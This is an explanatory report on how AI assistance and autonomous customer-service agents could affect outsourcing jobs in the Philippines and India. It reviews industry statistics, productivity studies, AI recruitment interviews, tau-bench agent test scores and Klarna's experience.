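# AI Agents and Outsourced Service Work: How Fast Jobs Could Go, and the Economic and Political Effects

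## The outsourcing industry and the economies that depend on it

Business-process outsourcing (BPO) means paying another company, often abroad, to run customer service or office work such as claims, billing and bookkeeping. India and the Philippines are the two largest sellers of these services. Companies in countries such as the United States and Britain send them work that needs English, a computer and some training because it costs a fraction of what it would at home. AI software can now do part of that work, in some cases with no person involved. How fast the jobs could go, and how their loss would affect economies and elections, depends a good deal on what these countries sell and how many people make a living from it.

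Trade bodies in India and the Philippines use a wider label, IT-BPM, which covers both information technology services and business-process work. The Philippine industry is mostly customer service and back-office work, while the Indian industry is mostly software.

### What companies buy from abroad

Contact centres, which handle customers' calls, chats and emails, are still the core of the Philippine outsourcing industry. The industry had 1.89 million full-time workers and $40.3 billion of revenue in 2025, according to *Industry Overview* (2026) by IBPAP, the country's IT-BPM association. Contact centres and business processes, which IBPAP counts as one segment, accounted for 1.68 million of those workers and $33.9 billion of the revenue.

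Besides telephone work, that segment includes finance and accounting, human resources, and content moderation, which the trade calls "trust and safety" (checking users' posts against a platform's rules). About 200,000 Filipinos work on healthcare accounts, where they code treatments for insurers, send bills, process claims and follow up on claims that insurers refuse. A separate segment of about 190,000 people maintains and tests software and runs networks and data centres.

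AMRO, the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, which monitors East Asian economies, classifies the industry's largest segment as contact-centre work and estimates that it made up 89% of the industry's employment in 2024. This overstates how many people talk to customers. In the Philippine Statistics Authority's *2021 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry* (2023), customer relationship management accounted for 54.8% of IT-BPM jobs, and sales and telemarketing for another 17.5%. If those proportions still hold, about one million of today's 1.89 million workers serve customers and about 330,000 more sell to them.

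The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, surveys software exporters every year. Its latest survey estimated BPO exports at $56 billion in the year to March 2026, about a quarter of all software-services exports, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 bn in FY26* (2026). The bank broke down the previous year's $55.8 billion by activity. Accounting, auditing, bookkeeping and tax work came to $8.2 billion and business consulting to $3.8 billion. Three quarters of the total fell under "other BPO services", so the breakdown doesn't show how much of India's BPO exports is customer service.

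The buyers are mainly American. IBPAP attributes 65–70% of Philippine sales to North America and 15–20% to Europe. It ranks banks and insurers as the largest group of clients, followed by retailers, technology and telecoms companies, and healthcare. The United States buys 54.1% of India's software-services exports and the United Kingdom 15.4%.

Service work began to move overseas in volume in the 1990s, when international phone and data lines became cheap enough for customer calls. India had just opened its economy and set up software parks with tax breaks. The Philippines opened its telephone market to competition and, in 1995, passed a law creating special economic zones. Both countries had large numbers of English-speaking graduates and few office jobs for them. Lower wages were also a major attraction for clients, and they still are. A client pays on average about $20,100 a year for a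 full-time Philippine worker in contact-centre or business-process services, including the building, the supervisor and the outsourcing firm's profit. The median American customer-service representative earns a little over $40,000 in wages alone.

### How the contracts pay

Under most outsourcing contracts, clients have paid for workers' time. Under an hourly contract, the client pays for each hour a worker is available or on a call. Under a per-seat contract, the client pays a fixed monthly price for one full-time position, including desk, equipment and supervision. Clients often pay for back-office work by the transaction, such as each claim or invoice processed. Under an outcome contract, the client pays for a result, such as a resolved complaint or a collected debt.

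The choice of contract decides who gains when software takes over some of the work. For example, a client that buys 100 seats at the Philippine average pays $2.01 million a year. Suppose each worker resolves 10,000 contacts a year, and software then takes over a fifth of the contacts. Under a per-seat contract, the client cuts 20 seats and the outsourcing firm loses about $400,000 of revenue, so the firm has little reason to bring in the software itself. Under an outcome contract at $2.01 per resolved contact, the firm still bills $2.01 million with 80 workers and keeps the savings on labor, minus the cost of the software, until the client bargains the price down at renewal. Twenty jobs go in both cases, but the outcome contract gives the outsourcing firm itself a reason to cut them.

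NITI Aayog's *India's Technology Services* (2026), a roadmap from the Indian government's policy institute, lists the move from contracts based on billable hours to "result-driven engagements" as one of three transitions under way in the industry.

### Outsourcing firms and capability centres

Some multinationals own offshore offices, called global capability centres, and employ the staff directly instead of hiring an outsourcing firm. These centres may do the same work as an outsourcing firm, including customer support, but their "revenue" is largely an internal charge to the parent company. Because there is no outsourcing contract to renegotiate, the parent can automate at its own pace and keep the whole saving.

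The Philippines has around 160 such centres, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Philippine IT-BPM forecast to exceed 3% global average growth* (2026). IBPAP estimates that they employ 270,000 people and earn $32,300 per worker, compared with $20,100 in contact-centre and business-process services. The centres earn more because they do more finance and software work. The *Nasscom-Zinnov GCC Landscape Report 2026* (2026), by the Indian technology industry's association and a consultancy, counts 2,117 centres in India, with 2.36 million staff and $98.4 billion of revenue.

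In India, these capability centres seem to be taking work from the outsourcing firms. The ten largest listed IT companies had sales equal to 71.9% of the country's software-services exports in the year to March 2018 but only 45.8% eight years later, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026). The newspaper gives the centres as one possible explanation. If it is right, poor results at a well-known outsourcing company are weak evidence that work has left India, since some of it may have moved to capability centres there.

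### AI assistance and AI agents

AI assistance is software that suggests replies or steps to a human worker, who stays in charge of the conversation. During a call, it might find the right refund rule and draft an answer, which the worker can use, change or ignore.

An AI agent is software that handles a task from start to finish, including actions such as issuing a refund, without a person at each step. When it works, no employee handles the customer's call or message.

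In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan uses this distinction to explain why Philippine outsourcing was still adding jobs in 2025. A tool that helps a worker with a conversation does not necessarily replace the worker. The industry has since lowered its jobs target for 2028, however. Punongbayan also cautions that firms need fewer workers if each one handles more contacts and clients do not send more work, which applies to assistance as much as to agents.

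### How much the Philippines and India depend on it

Whether the Philippines or India depends more on outsourcing varies with the measure used. The table compares the Philippine industry and its largest segment with the whole Indian technology industry and its capability centres. The Indian totals come from Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) and, for jobs, from Outlook Business' *Indian Tech Industry Revenues to Grow 6.1% to $315 Bn in FY26*. The capability centres' exports and share of GDP come from Dun & Bradstreet's *GCC 2026 Bengaluru Edition* (2026). The employment shares for 2025 and 2026 are jobs divided by total employment, taken as 48.9 million in the Philippines and roughly 600 million in India. The Philippine total follows from Ogerio (2025), which reported that 11.3 million digital-economy workers made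 up 23.1% of employment in 2024.

| | Jobs | Export receipts | Share of GDP | Share of employment | Main cities | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, all IT-BPM (2025) | 1.89 million | $40.3 billion | just over 8% | about 3.9% | Metro Manila, Cebu | IBPAP; AMRO |
| Philippines, contact centres and business processes (2025) | 1.68 million | $33.9 billion | about 7% | about 3.4% | Metro Manila, Cebu | IBPAP |
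| India, whole technology industry (year to March 2026) | 5.95 million | $246 billion | nearly 7% | about 1% | Bengaluru, Hyderabad, Chennai, Pune, Delhi region | Nasscom; Outlook Business; NITI Aayog |
| India, capability centres only (jobs 2026, other figures 2025) | 2.36 million | $62 billion (net) | 2% | about 0.4% | Bengaluru and others | Nasscom and Zinnov; Dun & Bradstreet |

India's industry has three times as many workers as the Philippine one and six times the exports. (Nasscom's later figure for technology exports, cited by Business Standard, is higher, at $264.4 billion.) Yet it employs only a small part of India's workforce. According to India's Press Information Bureau, all services together provide nearly 30% of the country's jobs and added almost 40 million of them in six years. That increase is more than six times the entire technology workforce. The industry has a large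 share of GDP but a tiny share of jobs because its workers produce far more than the average Indian. Dun & Bradstreet estimates value added per head in capability centres at about $32,500, more than eleven times the national average. The gap is smaller in the Philippines, where the industry accounts for around 8% of GDP and 4% of jobs, so a given percentage cut there would affect a much larger share of the working population. It would also affect the country's foreign income. AMRO ranks the industry second only to remittances from Filipinos abroad as a source of foreign exchange, and credits it with about 64% of services exports in 2024.

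The Philippine figures are probably on the high side, partly because the 8% compares the industry's gross revenue with GDP, which counts only value added. In the official survey for 2021, pay and the surplus of revenue over expenses together came to about 58% of revenue. At that ratio, the industry's own contribution would be closer to 5% of GDP than 8%.

Estimates of the headcount also differ. The statistics authority's survey found 849,058 IT-BPM workers in 2021, while IBPAP counted 1.45 million. The Asian Productivity Organization's *AI in the Philippine Information Technology and Business Process Management Sector* (2025) describes the survey as the closest government measure of the industry, so the gap is hard to dismiss. If the gap were proportionally the same today, the industry would have about 1.1 million workers, or 2.3% of national employment. In the survey, only 37% of revenue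 came from transactions outside the country, whereas IBPAP presents all of the industry's revenue as exports. Some of that difference may be due to bookkeeping, since a local office that bills its foreign client's Philippine affiliate could report a domestic sale. Even with 1.1 million workers, the industry's share of employment in the Philippines would be more than double its share in India.

Countries with smaller outsourcing industries compete for the same clients. The Manila Bulletin lists Egypt, Poland, South Africa, Vietnam, Malaysia and Colombia as emerging rivals, and Jamaica, Costa Rica and Kenya also sell contact-centre work. A small country can depend on outsourcing as heavily as the Philippines does with far fewer jobs. Jamaica has about 1.4 million workers, so about 55,000 outsourcing jobs would give it the same share of employment in outsourcing as the Philippines.

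### Why some cities depend on it far more than their countries

Outsourced work is concentrated in certain cities, so national averages hide most of the dependence on it. In Hyderabad, the clearest case, the IT industry had 946,000 employees and $32.2 billion of exports in the year to March 2024, according to IBEF, an Indian trade-promotion body. If four in ten of the metropolitan area's roughly 11 million people work, which is about normal for urban India, the industry employs around one worker in five there, compared with one in a hundred nationally. Dun & Bradstreet finds similar clustering around Bengaluru, whose state, Karnataka, has about 30% of India's capability centres and 32% of their staff.

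Outsourcing work concentrates in big cities partly because of the size of its sites. An outsourcing firm wants hundreds of trained people in one building, with reliable power and data lines, and only big cities can supply them year after year. Philippine customer-relationship establishments averaged 1,043 workers in 2021, compared with 385 for IT-BPM as a whole. Tax policy adds to the concentration because the incentives are tied to particular sites. AMRO notes that 71% of the 427 zones registered with the Philippine Economic Zone Authority in 2024 were IT parks and centres.

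Places outside Metro Manila are also at risk. The Philippine Statistics Authority's *2021 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry* shows that administrative and support service establishments, which include call centres, were largest on average in Central Visayas, the region around Cebu. They averaged 323 workers there, against 241 in Metro Manila. Cebu is smaller than the capital, so it has fewer other employers that could hire the staff of a closed centre.

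### Who does the work

Detailed profiles of the Philippine BPO workforce are old. Women held 53.5% of BPO jobs in 2010, according to the Philippine Statistics Authority. *Business process outsourcing in the Philippines challenges for decent work*, an International Labour Organization study (Errighi, Bodwell and Khatiwada, 2016), also found that most workers were women, and that women were concentrated in lower-paid, lower-skilled jobs.

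In a Philippine Statistics Authority survey of entry-level BPO vacancies in the early 2010s, 82.6% required at least some college, but only 14.7% preferred graduates. The typical recruit had therefore started a degree and perhaps not finished it, and people in that position had few other routes into formal office work. The survey provides only limited evidence on age, but nearly a quarter of vacancies preferred applicants aged 25 to 30.

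IT-BPM jobs pay well by local standards. Employees averaged 440,411 pesos (roughly $8,900) in 2021, about two and a half times the 168,000 pesos or so earned in a full year at Metro Manila's minimum wage of 537 pesos a day. A closer comparison is with administrative and support services, which include employment agencies and office administration. Pay there averaged 334,524 pesos in 2022, according to the Philippine Statistics Authority's *2022 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry*, and that average already includes call centres. However, the IT-BPM average overstates what call-centre workers earn because it includes software publishers, who averaged 2.47 million pesos, and finance and accounting staff, who averaged about 891,000.

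Context's *Lacking job security, Filipino call centre workers face AI threat* reports that workers complain of low salaries and insecurity, even though their jobs seem enviable. In 2010 about a quarter of BPO workers were not regular employees, and most of these were still on probation. Errighi and colleagues found almost no trade unions in the industry, so most workers must negotiate alone if their employer decides to cut jobs.

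## What AI assistance does to customer-service work

Contact centres always have many beginners on the phones because attrition, the share of workers who leave each year, is high. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year and that each departure costs an American employer $10,000 to $20,000. Their study, the best known in this field, found that AI assistance helps beginners a great deal and the best workers hardly at all. This could make offshore workers more attractive to clients or let clients manage with fewer of them.

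### The rollout at a software company

The company in the study sells business software to small firms in the United States. Its support workers answer typed questions on topics such as payroll, taxes and locked accounts, and a chat takes about 40 minutes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on three million chats and 5,172 workers, some employed by the company and others by outsourcing firms. About 89% of the workers were outside the United States, mostly in the Philippines, so the results are directly relevant to outsourced work.

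The tool's developer built it on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The developer then trained the model on past customer chats, labelled by outcomes such as how long they took and whether the worker solved the problem, and gave extra weight to chats by the best workers. During a chat, the tool shows suggested replies and links to technical documents to the worker but not the customer. On average, workers followed 38% of the suggestions.

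The company could not give everyone the tool at once. Each worker needed a three-hour training session, only two people could teach it, and the budget capped the number of users. In the average team, the share of workers with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. Because the rollout was staggered, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare the change in workers' output after they got the tool with the change over the same months among co-workers without it. They also adjusted for experience, since workers improve over time even without the tool.

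Access to the tool raised the number of problems a worker resolved per hour by 0.30, from an average of 1.97, or about 15%. The often-quoted figure of 14% comes from the 2023 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. A cruder comparison, which adjusts only for date and location, gives 24%, which is too high partly because managers chose who got the tool first and picked workers who were already faster. To check that these choices did not also distort the 15%, the economists ran the analysis again using the date when a worker's team first got access, and found an even larger gain. A pilot with about 50 workers, half of them chosen at random to get the tool, gave similar results. However, the economists could not identify the pilot's control group from the records, so they used all other workers who lacked the tool as the comparison.

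The gain came mainly from speed. Chats had averaged 43 minutes and became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more chats at the same time. They solved about the same share of problems as before (82%), and customer satisfaction scores did not change.

### Who gained

With the AI tool, the least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured skill by speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before workers got the tool. Newer workers also gained more. Those in their first month resolved 0.7 more problems per hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing.

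New workers started at about 1.8 resolutions per hour and reached 2.5 in two months with the AI tool, compared with eight to ten months without it. The most skilled workers solved a slightly smaller share of problems with the tool, and their customer satisfaction scores also fell slightly. They may have accepted adequate suggestions when they would otherwise have written something better.

The gains did not necessarily raise workers' pay. Managers at the company estimated that bonuses for meeting targets made up 20–40% of a typical worker's income, so faster work may have raised pay at first. But they also said that firms commonly raise targets when too many workers meet them.

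### How novices learned from the tool

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute this pattern to the tool passing the best workers' habits to everyone else. That would explain why the best workers didn't gain, since the tool was mostly suggesting their own methods to them. The wording of the chats also fits this explanation. Among workers with the tool, the similarity between low-skilled and high-skilled workers' text rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical in meaning, and the low-skilled workers' writing changed more. This evidence is only suggestive, because the topics of the chats may have changed too.

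Outages provide better evidence of whether workers learn from the tool. On the morning of 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's test crashed the system, and almost all chats went ahead without suggestions. During such outages, workers finished chats roughly 15–25% faster than before they had ever used the tool. If they had only been copying its suggestions, they should have gone back to their old speed. The effect was small after only a month of use and grew with further use. It appeared only among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that workers had learned something they could use on their own.

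The tool helped most with moderately rare problems, where it cut chat time by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common ones. Even beginners soon learn how to reset a password. A question about an unusual tax rule may be new to the worker, but the tool can draw on past chats about it.

### Customer tone and attrition

Customers were more polite to workers who had the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a language model to score the tone of customers' messages from –1 to 1, and the average score rose by 0.18, or half a standard deviation. Requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% of chats. The developer had trained the tool to favour sympathetic replies, which may be part of the reason.

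Among workers with less than six months' experience, attrition was 10 percentage points lower for those with the tool, against a baseline of 25%. The evidence for this result is weaker than for the productivity finding. A worker leaves only once, so the study can't compare the same person's attrition before and after getting the tool, and managers may have given it to people they expected to stay.

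### Smaller gains at Alibaba, and coaching in Europe

An experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba found much smaller gains. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 support workers on its Taobao shopping site, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 of them, chosen at random, an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. These workers identified problems 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter, or about five seconds. Customers rated them slightly higher, by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but were no less likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

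One reason is that workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that even when workers did use them, chats were just 4.1% shorter. There was also less time to save. A Taobao chat lasts under eight minutes and follows standard procedures, and workers need only 36 seconds on average to identify the problem. At the software company, diagnosis took up most of a 40-minute chat. Much outsourced customer service is probably closer to Taobao's refunds and late deliveries than to payroll software, so 15% looks too high as an industry average, at least with tools of that generation.

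The best fifth of Alibaba's workers did worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers contacted support again. These workers were handling several chats at once, and they left each customer waiting longer when they used the assistant.

AI can also raise workers' output when only their trainers use it. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) examines 147 call-centre workers at a large asset manager in Western Europe. Trainers used to pick three of a worker's calls to review before each coaching session. In 2023 the trainers of two of the five teams began to receive software reports on every call. The software was an older kind of AI that sorts calls into preset categories and does not generate text. Call handling time fell by about 10%, and by 17% for newer workers and 7% for longer-serving ones. The workers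 had no direct access to the software, so any gain from it must have come through the coaching, which supports the idea that AI can teach. But only two teams' trainers received the reports, so some other change in those teams could explain part of the result.

Those workers did not take more calls on an average day, because customers decide how many calls come in. When workers in such a call centre work faster, they first get more time between calls. The employer saves money only when it schedules fewer people.

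### AI interviewers for Philippine recruits

High attrition also means constant hiring, and AI can do part of that work. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company owned by the outsourcing group Teleperformance. PSG was filling entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines that paid 16,000 to 25,000 pesos (about $280 to $435) a month.

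Between March and June 2025, the experiment randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The voice agent disclosed that it was an AI and used the same question guide as the recruiters. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed each applicant's interview and test scores and decided whether to hire them.

| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
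|---|---|---|
| Applications | 40,103 | 13,557 |
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% |
| Still employed after one month, among those who started | 82% | 82% |

Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. Those who started were no more likely to stay than starters in the other group (last row, calculated from Jabarian and Henkel's counts). More of the AI group were in the job after a month because recruiters found more applicants good enough to hire and more of those turned up for work. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the workers hired. AI interviews therefore seem to have increased the number of suitable recruits without lowering their quality.

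The likely reason is that the AI interviews were more thorough. They covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for human recruiters. Most of PSG's recruiters had expected AI interviews to be lower quality. Of the applicants offered a choice, 78% picked the voice agent. However, 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7% ended because of technical faults.

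AI interviews may not save money in the Philippines. Jabarian and Henkel roughly estimate that a human interview there costs about $2.48 and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03. The low wages that attract clients to the country also weaken the case for automating work there. Recruiters took longer to decide after AI interviews, and the median time to fill a job rose from 19 to 22 days. PSG supplied the data, and Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the company after the study, but he and Henkel had registered their design in advance.

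### More offshore work, or fewer workers?

If AI assistance narrows the gap between beginners and experienced workers, more work could move offshore. Some clients keep customer service in their own country because they worry that a new worker abroad will not know the product or will be hard to understand. AI assistance reduces both problems. At the software company, it improved written English more among workers in the Philippines than among those in the United States. Teleperformance also uses software in India that softens workers' accents as they speak, according to CX Today. A client that can get nearly the same service from a beginner in Manila for less than half the price has a good reason to move more work there.

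The same finding could also mean fewer jobs. People contact customer service mostly because something has gone wrong, and faster answers do not cause more problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that if the number of contacts stays the same, the software company could handle them with 12% fewer hours of work. They add that better service might encourage customers to ask for help more often, which would offset some of the loss. AI assistance also improves the work of beginners in the client's own country, so the advantage of sending work abroad may not grow much.

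Both effects may well happen together, and the number of offshore jobs would then depend on which is larger. If each offshore worker resolves 15% more contacts, the number of contacts sent offshore has to rise by 15% to keep employment constant. The business school IESE (2026) argues that AI could either reverse or reinforce the old division of service work between rich and emerging economies, depending on how good AI becomes at solving problems.

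Clients' records could settle the question if they showed how many contacts each client had, where workers handled them and how many hours that took, before and after the client adopted AI assistance. If assistance draws work offshore, contacts handled abroad should rise by more than output per worker, and support jobs in the client's country should decline. If it mainly saves labour, contacts handled abroad should stay roughly level while hours fall both there and in the client's country. The comparison would be more reliable if clients adopted AI assistance at different times. None of these studies has such data, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not observe wages or the company's total demand for labour.

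National job totals are weak evidence of how AI assistance affects employment. Fortune reports that call-centre employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled. A large net loss from AI assistance before 2026 is therefore unlikely, but the growth began years before these tools arrived and might have been faster without them.

Both predictions also assume that a person stays in the conversation, as in the rollouts at the software company and Taobao. Those tools date from 2020 to early 2024. Newer models might help experienced workers as well as beginners, but they can also take over more of the work. In a later Alibaba experiment, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), workers supervise an AI agent instead of choosing among its suggestions. Once an AI agent can resolve a contact alone, the client no longer needs a beginner in Manila to do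 it, even one who learns quickly.

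## AI agents that serve customers without a person

An AI agent replaces a worker's time only on the contacts it finishes alone. On every other contact, the client pays for both the software and a person. The effect on jobs therefore depends heavily on the resolution rate, the share of contacts in which the agent solves the problem without a person. Companies have announced rates of 70% or 80%, but some of these figures may include customers who gave up. Two well-known companies that moved work to AI later went back to using more people.

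### One contact, step by step

An AI service agent is a language model connected to a company's software. The company gives the model written instructions and tools, which are commands such as "look up order" or "issue refund". At each step, the model produces either a message to the customer or a command. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result, which the model uses in its next step.

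When a bank customer calls about a card payment she did not make, the AI agent must first confirm who she is, usually from a name, an email address or a code. Over the phone, this step is the main bottleneck. In *τ³-Bench*, a set of tests from Sierra, a company that builds AI service agents, a single misheard letter could make the identity check fail, and then the rest of the call failed too.

Next, the agent needs the bank's rules on disputed payments, which may be spread across several documents out of hundreds. It then has to freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in the right order. The right order can be less obvious. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wants to dispute a payment and also raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, but many agents handled the requests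 in the order she made them.

The agent should also check its own actions and the customer's claims against the bank's records. In another of Shi and colleagues' cases, the system showed that a dispute was still under review, but the customer claimed that the bank had approved all her disputes and asked for the money. Many agents went ahead without checking.

Finally, the agent has to recognise when to hand the customer to a person, and pass on what it has found out so that the customer does not have to start again. The bank saves little if the agent hands customers over too readily, but the agent makes expensive mistakes if it holds on to them too long.

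### Why reported resolution rates can be too high

Some companies report containment, the share of contacts that end without reaching a person. This measure counts a customer who gives up in frustration, or who hangs up and sends an email instead, as a success. If 300 of 1,000 customers reach a person, the company can report a containment rate of 70%. But if 120 of the other 700 gave up and 80 came back the next day with the same problem, the AI agent resolved only 500 contacts, or 50%.

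The technology chief of the digital bank Lunar says that 80% of customer sessions end without needing to pass the customer to a person (Andersen, 2026, *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*). He also says that 70% of those sessions get the top satisfaction score, a better result than when people answered everything. If every customer gave a score, 56% of all sessions would have both stayed with the AI and received the top score. The share of sessions in which the AI resolved the customer's problem could be higher, since a customer can get an answer and still give a middling score, but it is probably no more than 80%.

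Salesforce, an American business software company, published both kinds of figure for its own help site. It told investors in February 2025 that its AI agent had resolved 84% of requests and that only 2% had needed a person. If Salesforce had reported containment, it could have claimed 98%, because that measure includes the 14% of requests that the agent neither resolved nor handed over.

A better test is whether the same customer contacts the company again about the same problem within a few days, through any channel. Ni and colleagues used a three-day version of this measure at Alibaba, but companies rarely publish such figures.

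Even an accurate resolution rate can overstate the effect on jobs. A company may send only 60% of its contacts to the AI agent, in which case a 70% resolution rate means the agent resolves 42% of all contacts. The contacts that AI resolves also tend to be shorter. If half of all contacts take a worker four minutes and the other half take ten, an agent that resolves all the four-minute contacts removes 50% of contacts but only 29% of the workers' time spent on them.

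### The tau-bench tests

Company figures are hard to compare because each company has different customers and its own way of counting. A family of public tests called τ-bench (tau-bench) gives every model the same customers and rules. The original *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline, each with a customer database, a policy document and 13 to 15 tools. It has 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see.

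In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop accepts only one return or exchange per order, so she will choose whichever saves her more, but she wants to know both amounts. However pleasant the conversation was, the agent passes if the only change to the database is the bottle's return and its messages included $54.04 and $41.64.

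Customers bring the same kinds of problem thousands of times, so an agent that succeeds only now and then is of little use. Yao and colleagues therefore had the agents repeat each task and calculated pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. If it succeeded in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The overall score is the average across tasks. For example, an agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts scores 75% for one attempt, 54% for two, 21% for four and zero for eight.

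OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, completed 61% of shop tasks on a single attempt. When it tried each task eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than 25% of them. That figure would have been about 2% if every task had been equally hard for it, so GPT-4o must have been reliable on some tasks and almost always failed on others. A company can therefore give the AI agent the kinds of request it handles reliably and send the rest to people.

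Yao and colleagues also examined 36 shop tasks that GPT-4o failed. In just over half, it entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it broke or misunderstood a rule. For instance, it exchanged one of the two items a customer wanted to exchange, which used up the single exchange the shop allowed. In the rest, it dealt with only part of the request.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The newest airline and shop scores in the table come from *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026). The newest banking score comes from the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and the phone scores come from Sierra's *τ-voice*. All these scores are for a single attempt.

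| Test | Early score | Newest score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, by text | 35% (GPT-4o, June 2024) | 87% (GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2, October 2026) | Yao and colleagues; Yano and colleagues |
| Shop, by text | 61% (GPT-4o, June 2024) | 89% (Qwen3.5-397B, October 2026) | Yao and colleagues; Yano and colleagues |
| Bank, by text | 26% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51% (Qwen3.8 Max, December 2026) | Shi and colleagues; Artificial Analysis |
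| Airline, shop and telecom, by phone | 30% (gpt-realtime-1.0, August 2025) | 67% (Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, April 2026) | Sierra |

The top two models now score 99.1% on a telecom test in which the agent has to talk customers through fixing their own phones, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*. AI agents can handle nearly all routine text support of this kind, at least with simulated customers.

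The airline and shop scores may be near their limit too. Yano and colleagues, who translated the tests into Japanese, found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's script left out which of several payment cards to use, so the agent had to guess. Sierra had already corrected other tasks since 2024, which explains part of the improvement in scores.

Yano and colleagues also found a scoring fault that inflates weak models' scores. The original software discards attempts in which the model repeatedly returns an empty or garbled answer, instead of counting them as failures. Correcting this cut one small model's airline score from 93.3% to 28.7% but made little difference to the strongest models. The table uses the corrected scores for the newest airline and shop results.

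Models tended to do worse in Japanese than in English on the tasks that Yano and colleagues did not need to repair. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 85% in Japanese and 95% in English on the unrepaired airline tasks. This is bad news for the Philippines, because its main customers speak English, the language in which AI agents seem to work best.

The banking test is much harder because the agent has to find the rules for itself. Shi and colleagues wrote 698 documents for an imaginary bank, and the average task requires about 19 of them and between nine and ten commands. Some commands appear only in the documents, so an agent that misses the right page cannot carry them out. In March 2026, no model succeeded in all four attempts on more than 13.4% of tasks. Even when the researchers gave the agent every page it needed, the best score was only 40%.

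The best score on the banking test has doubled in about nine months, and it may still understate what AI can do. Muse Spark 1.3 came third on the test. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra above Muse Spark on its general index, but neither is in the banking test's top three, possibly because nobody has tested them on it.

Phone calls matter most for the Philippines, and the evidence on them is more mixed. Sierra's phone test uses the same 278 tasks as its text version but adds accents, street noise, bad lines and callers who interrupt. In April 2026, the best voice agent scored 67%, compared with about 85% for the best text agents. BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* reports that the same voice model scored only 52.1% in Artificial Analysis's own run. By August, the leader in Artificial Analysis (2026) completed 94.7%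 of tasks, but the tasks may have been different, so some of the increase may not be real progress.

Simulated customers are probably easier to serve than real ones. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs lack the slang, poor grammar and varying knowledge of real people. Real customers also bring problems that no test designer thought of. But many of them ask for something much simpler than a typical test task, such as a delivery date, so a test score cannot be used as an estimate of the resolution rate.

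### What happened at companies that tried it

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-known claim in February 2024. It said its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time workers. It also said customers were as satisfied as before and repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%.

The 700 was an estimate of how many full-time workers would be needed to do the assistant's work, although *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* (Chum, 2026) says in its headline that Klarna laid off 700 employees. Klarna bought its customer service mainly from outsourcing firms, so any job losses would have been mostly at those firms. The figure also suggests that the assistant handled mostly easy contacts. If a full-time worker works about 160 hours a month, 700 workers would have had less than three minutes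 for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Before the assistant, the average resolution time was 11 minutes, according to Klarna. Workers who handle several chats at once could account for part of the gap.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept its AI assistant, which it said in November 2025 was doing the work of 853 people. According to Chum (August 2026), Klarna still needs human experts for complicated cases. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announces an AI personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that shops for customers and deals with returns. Klarna's reversal was therefore partial, and it probably still buys fewer hours of human work per customer than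 it did in 2023.

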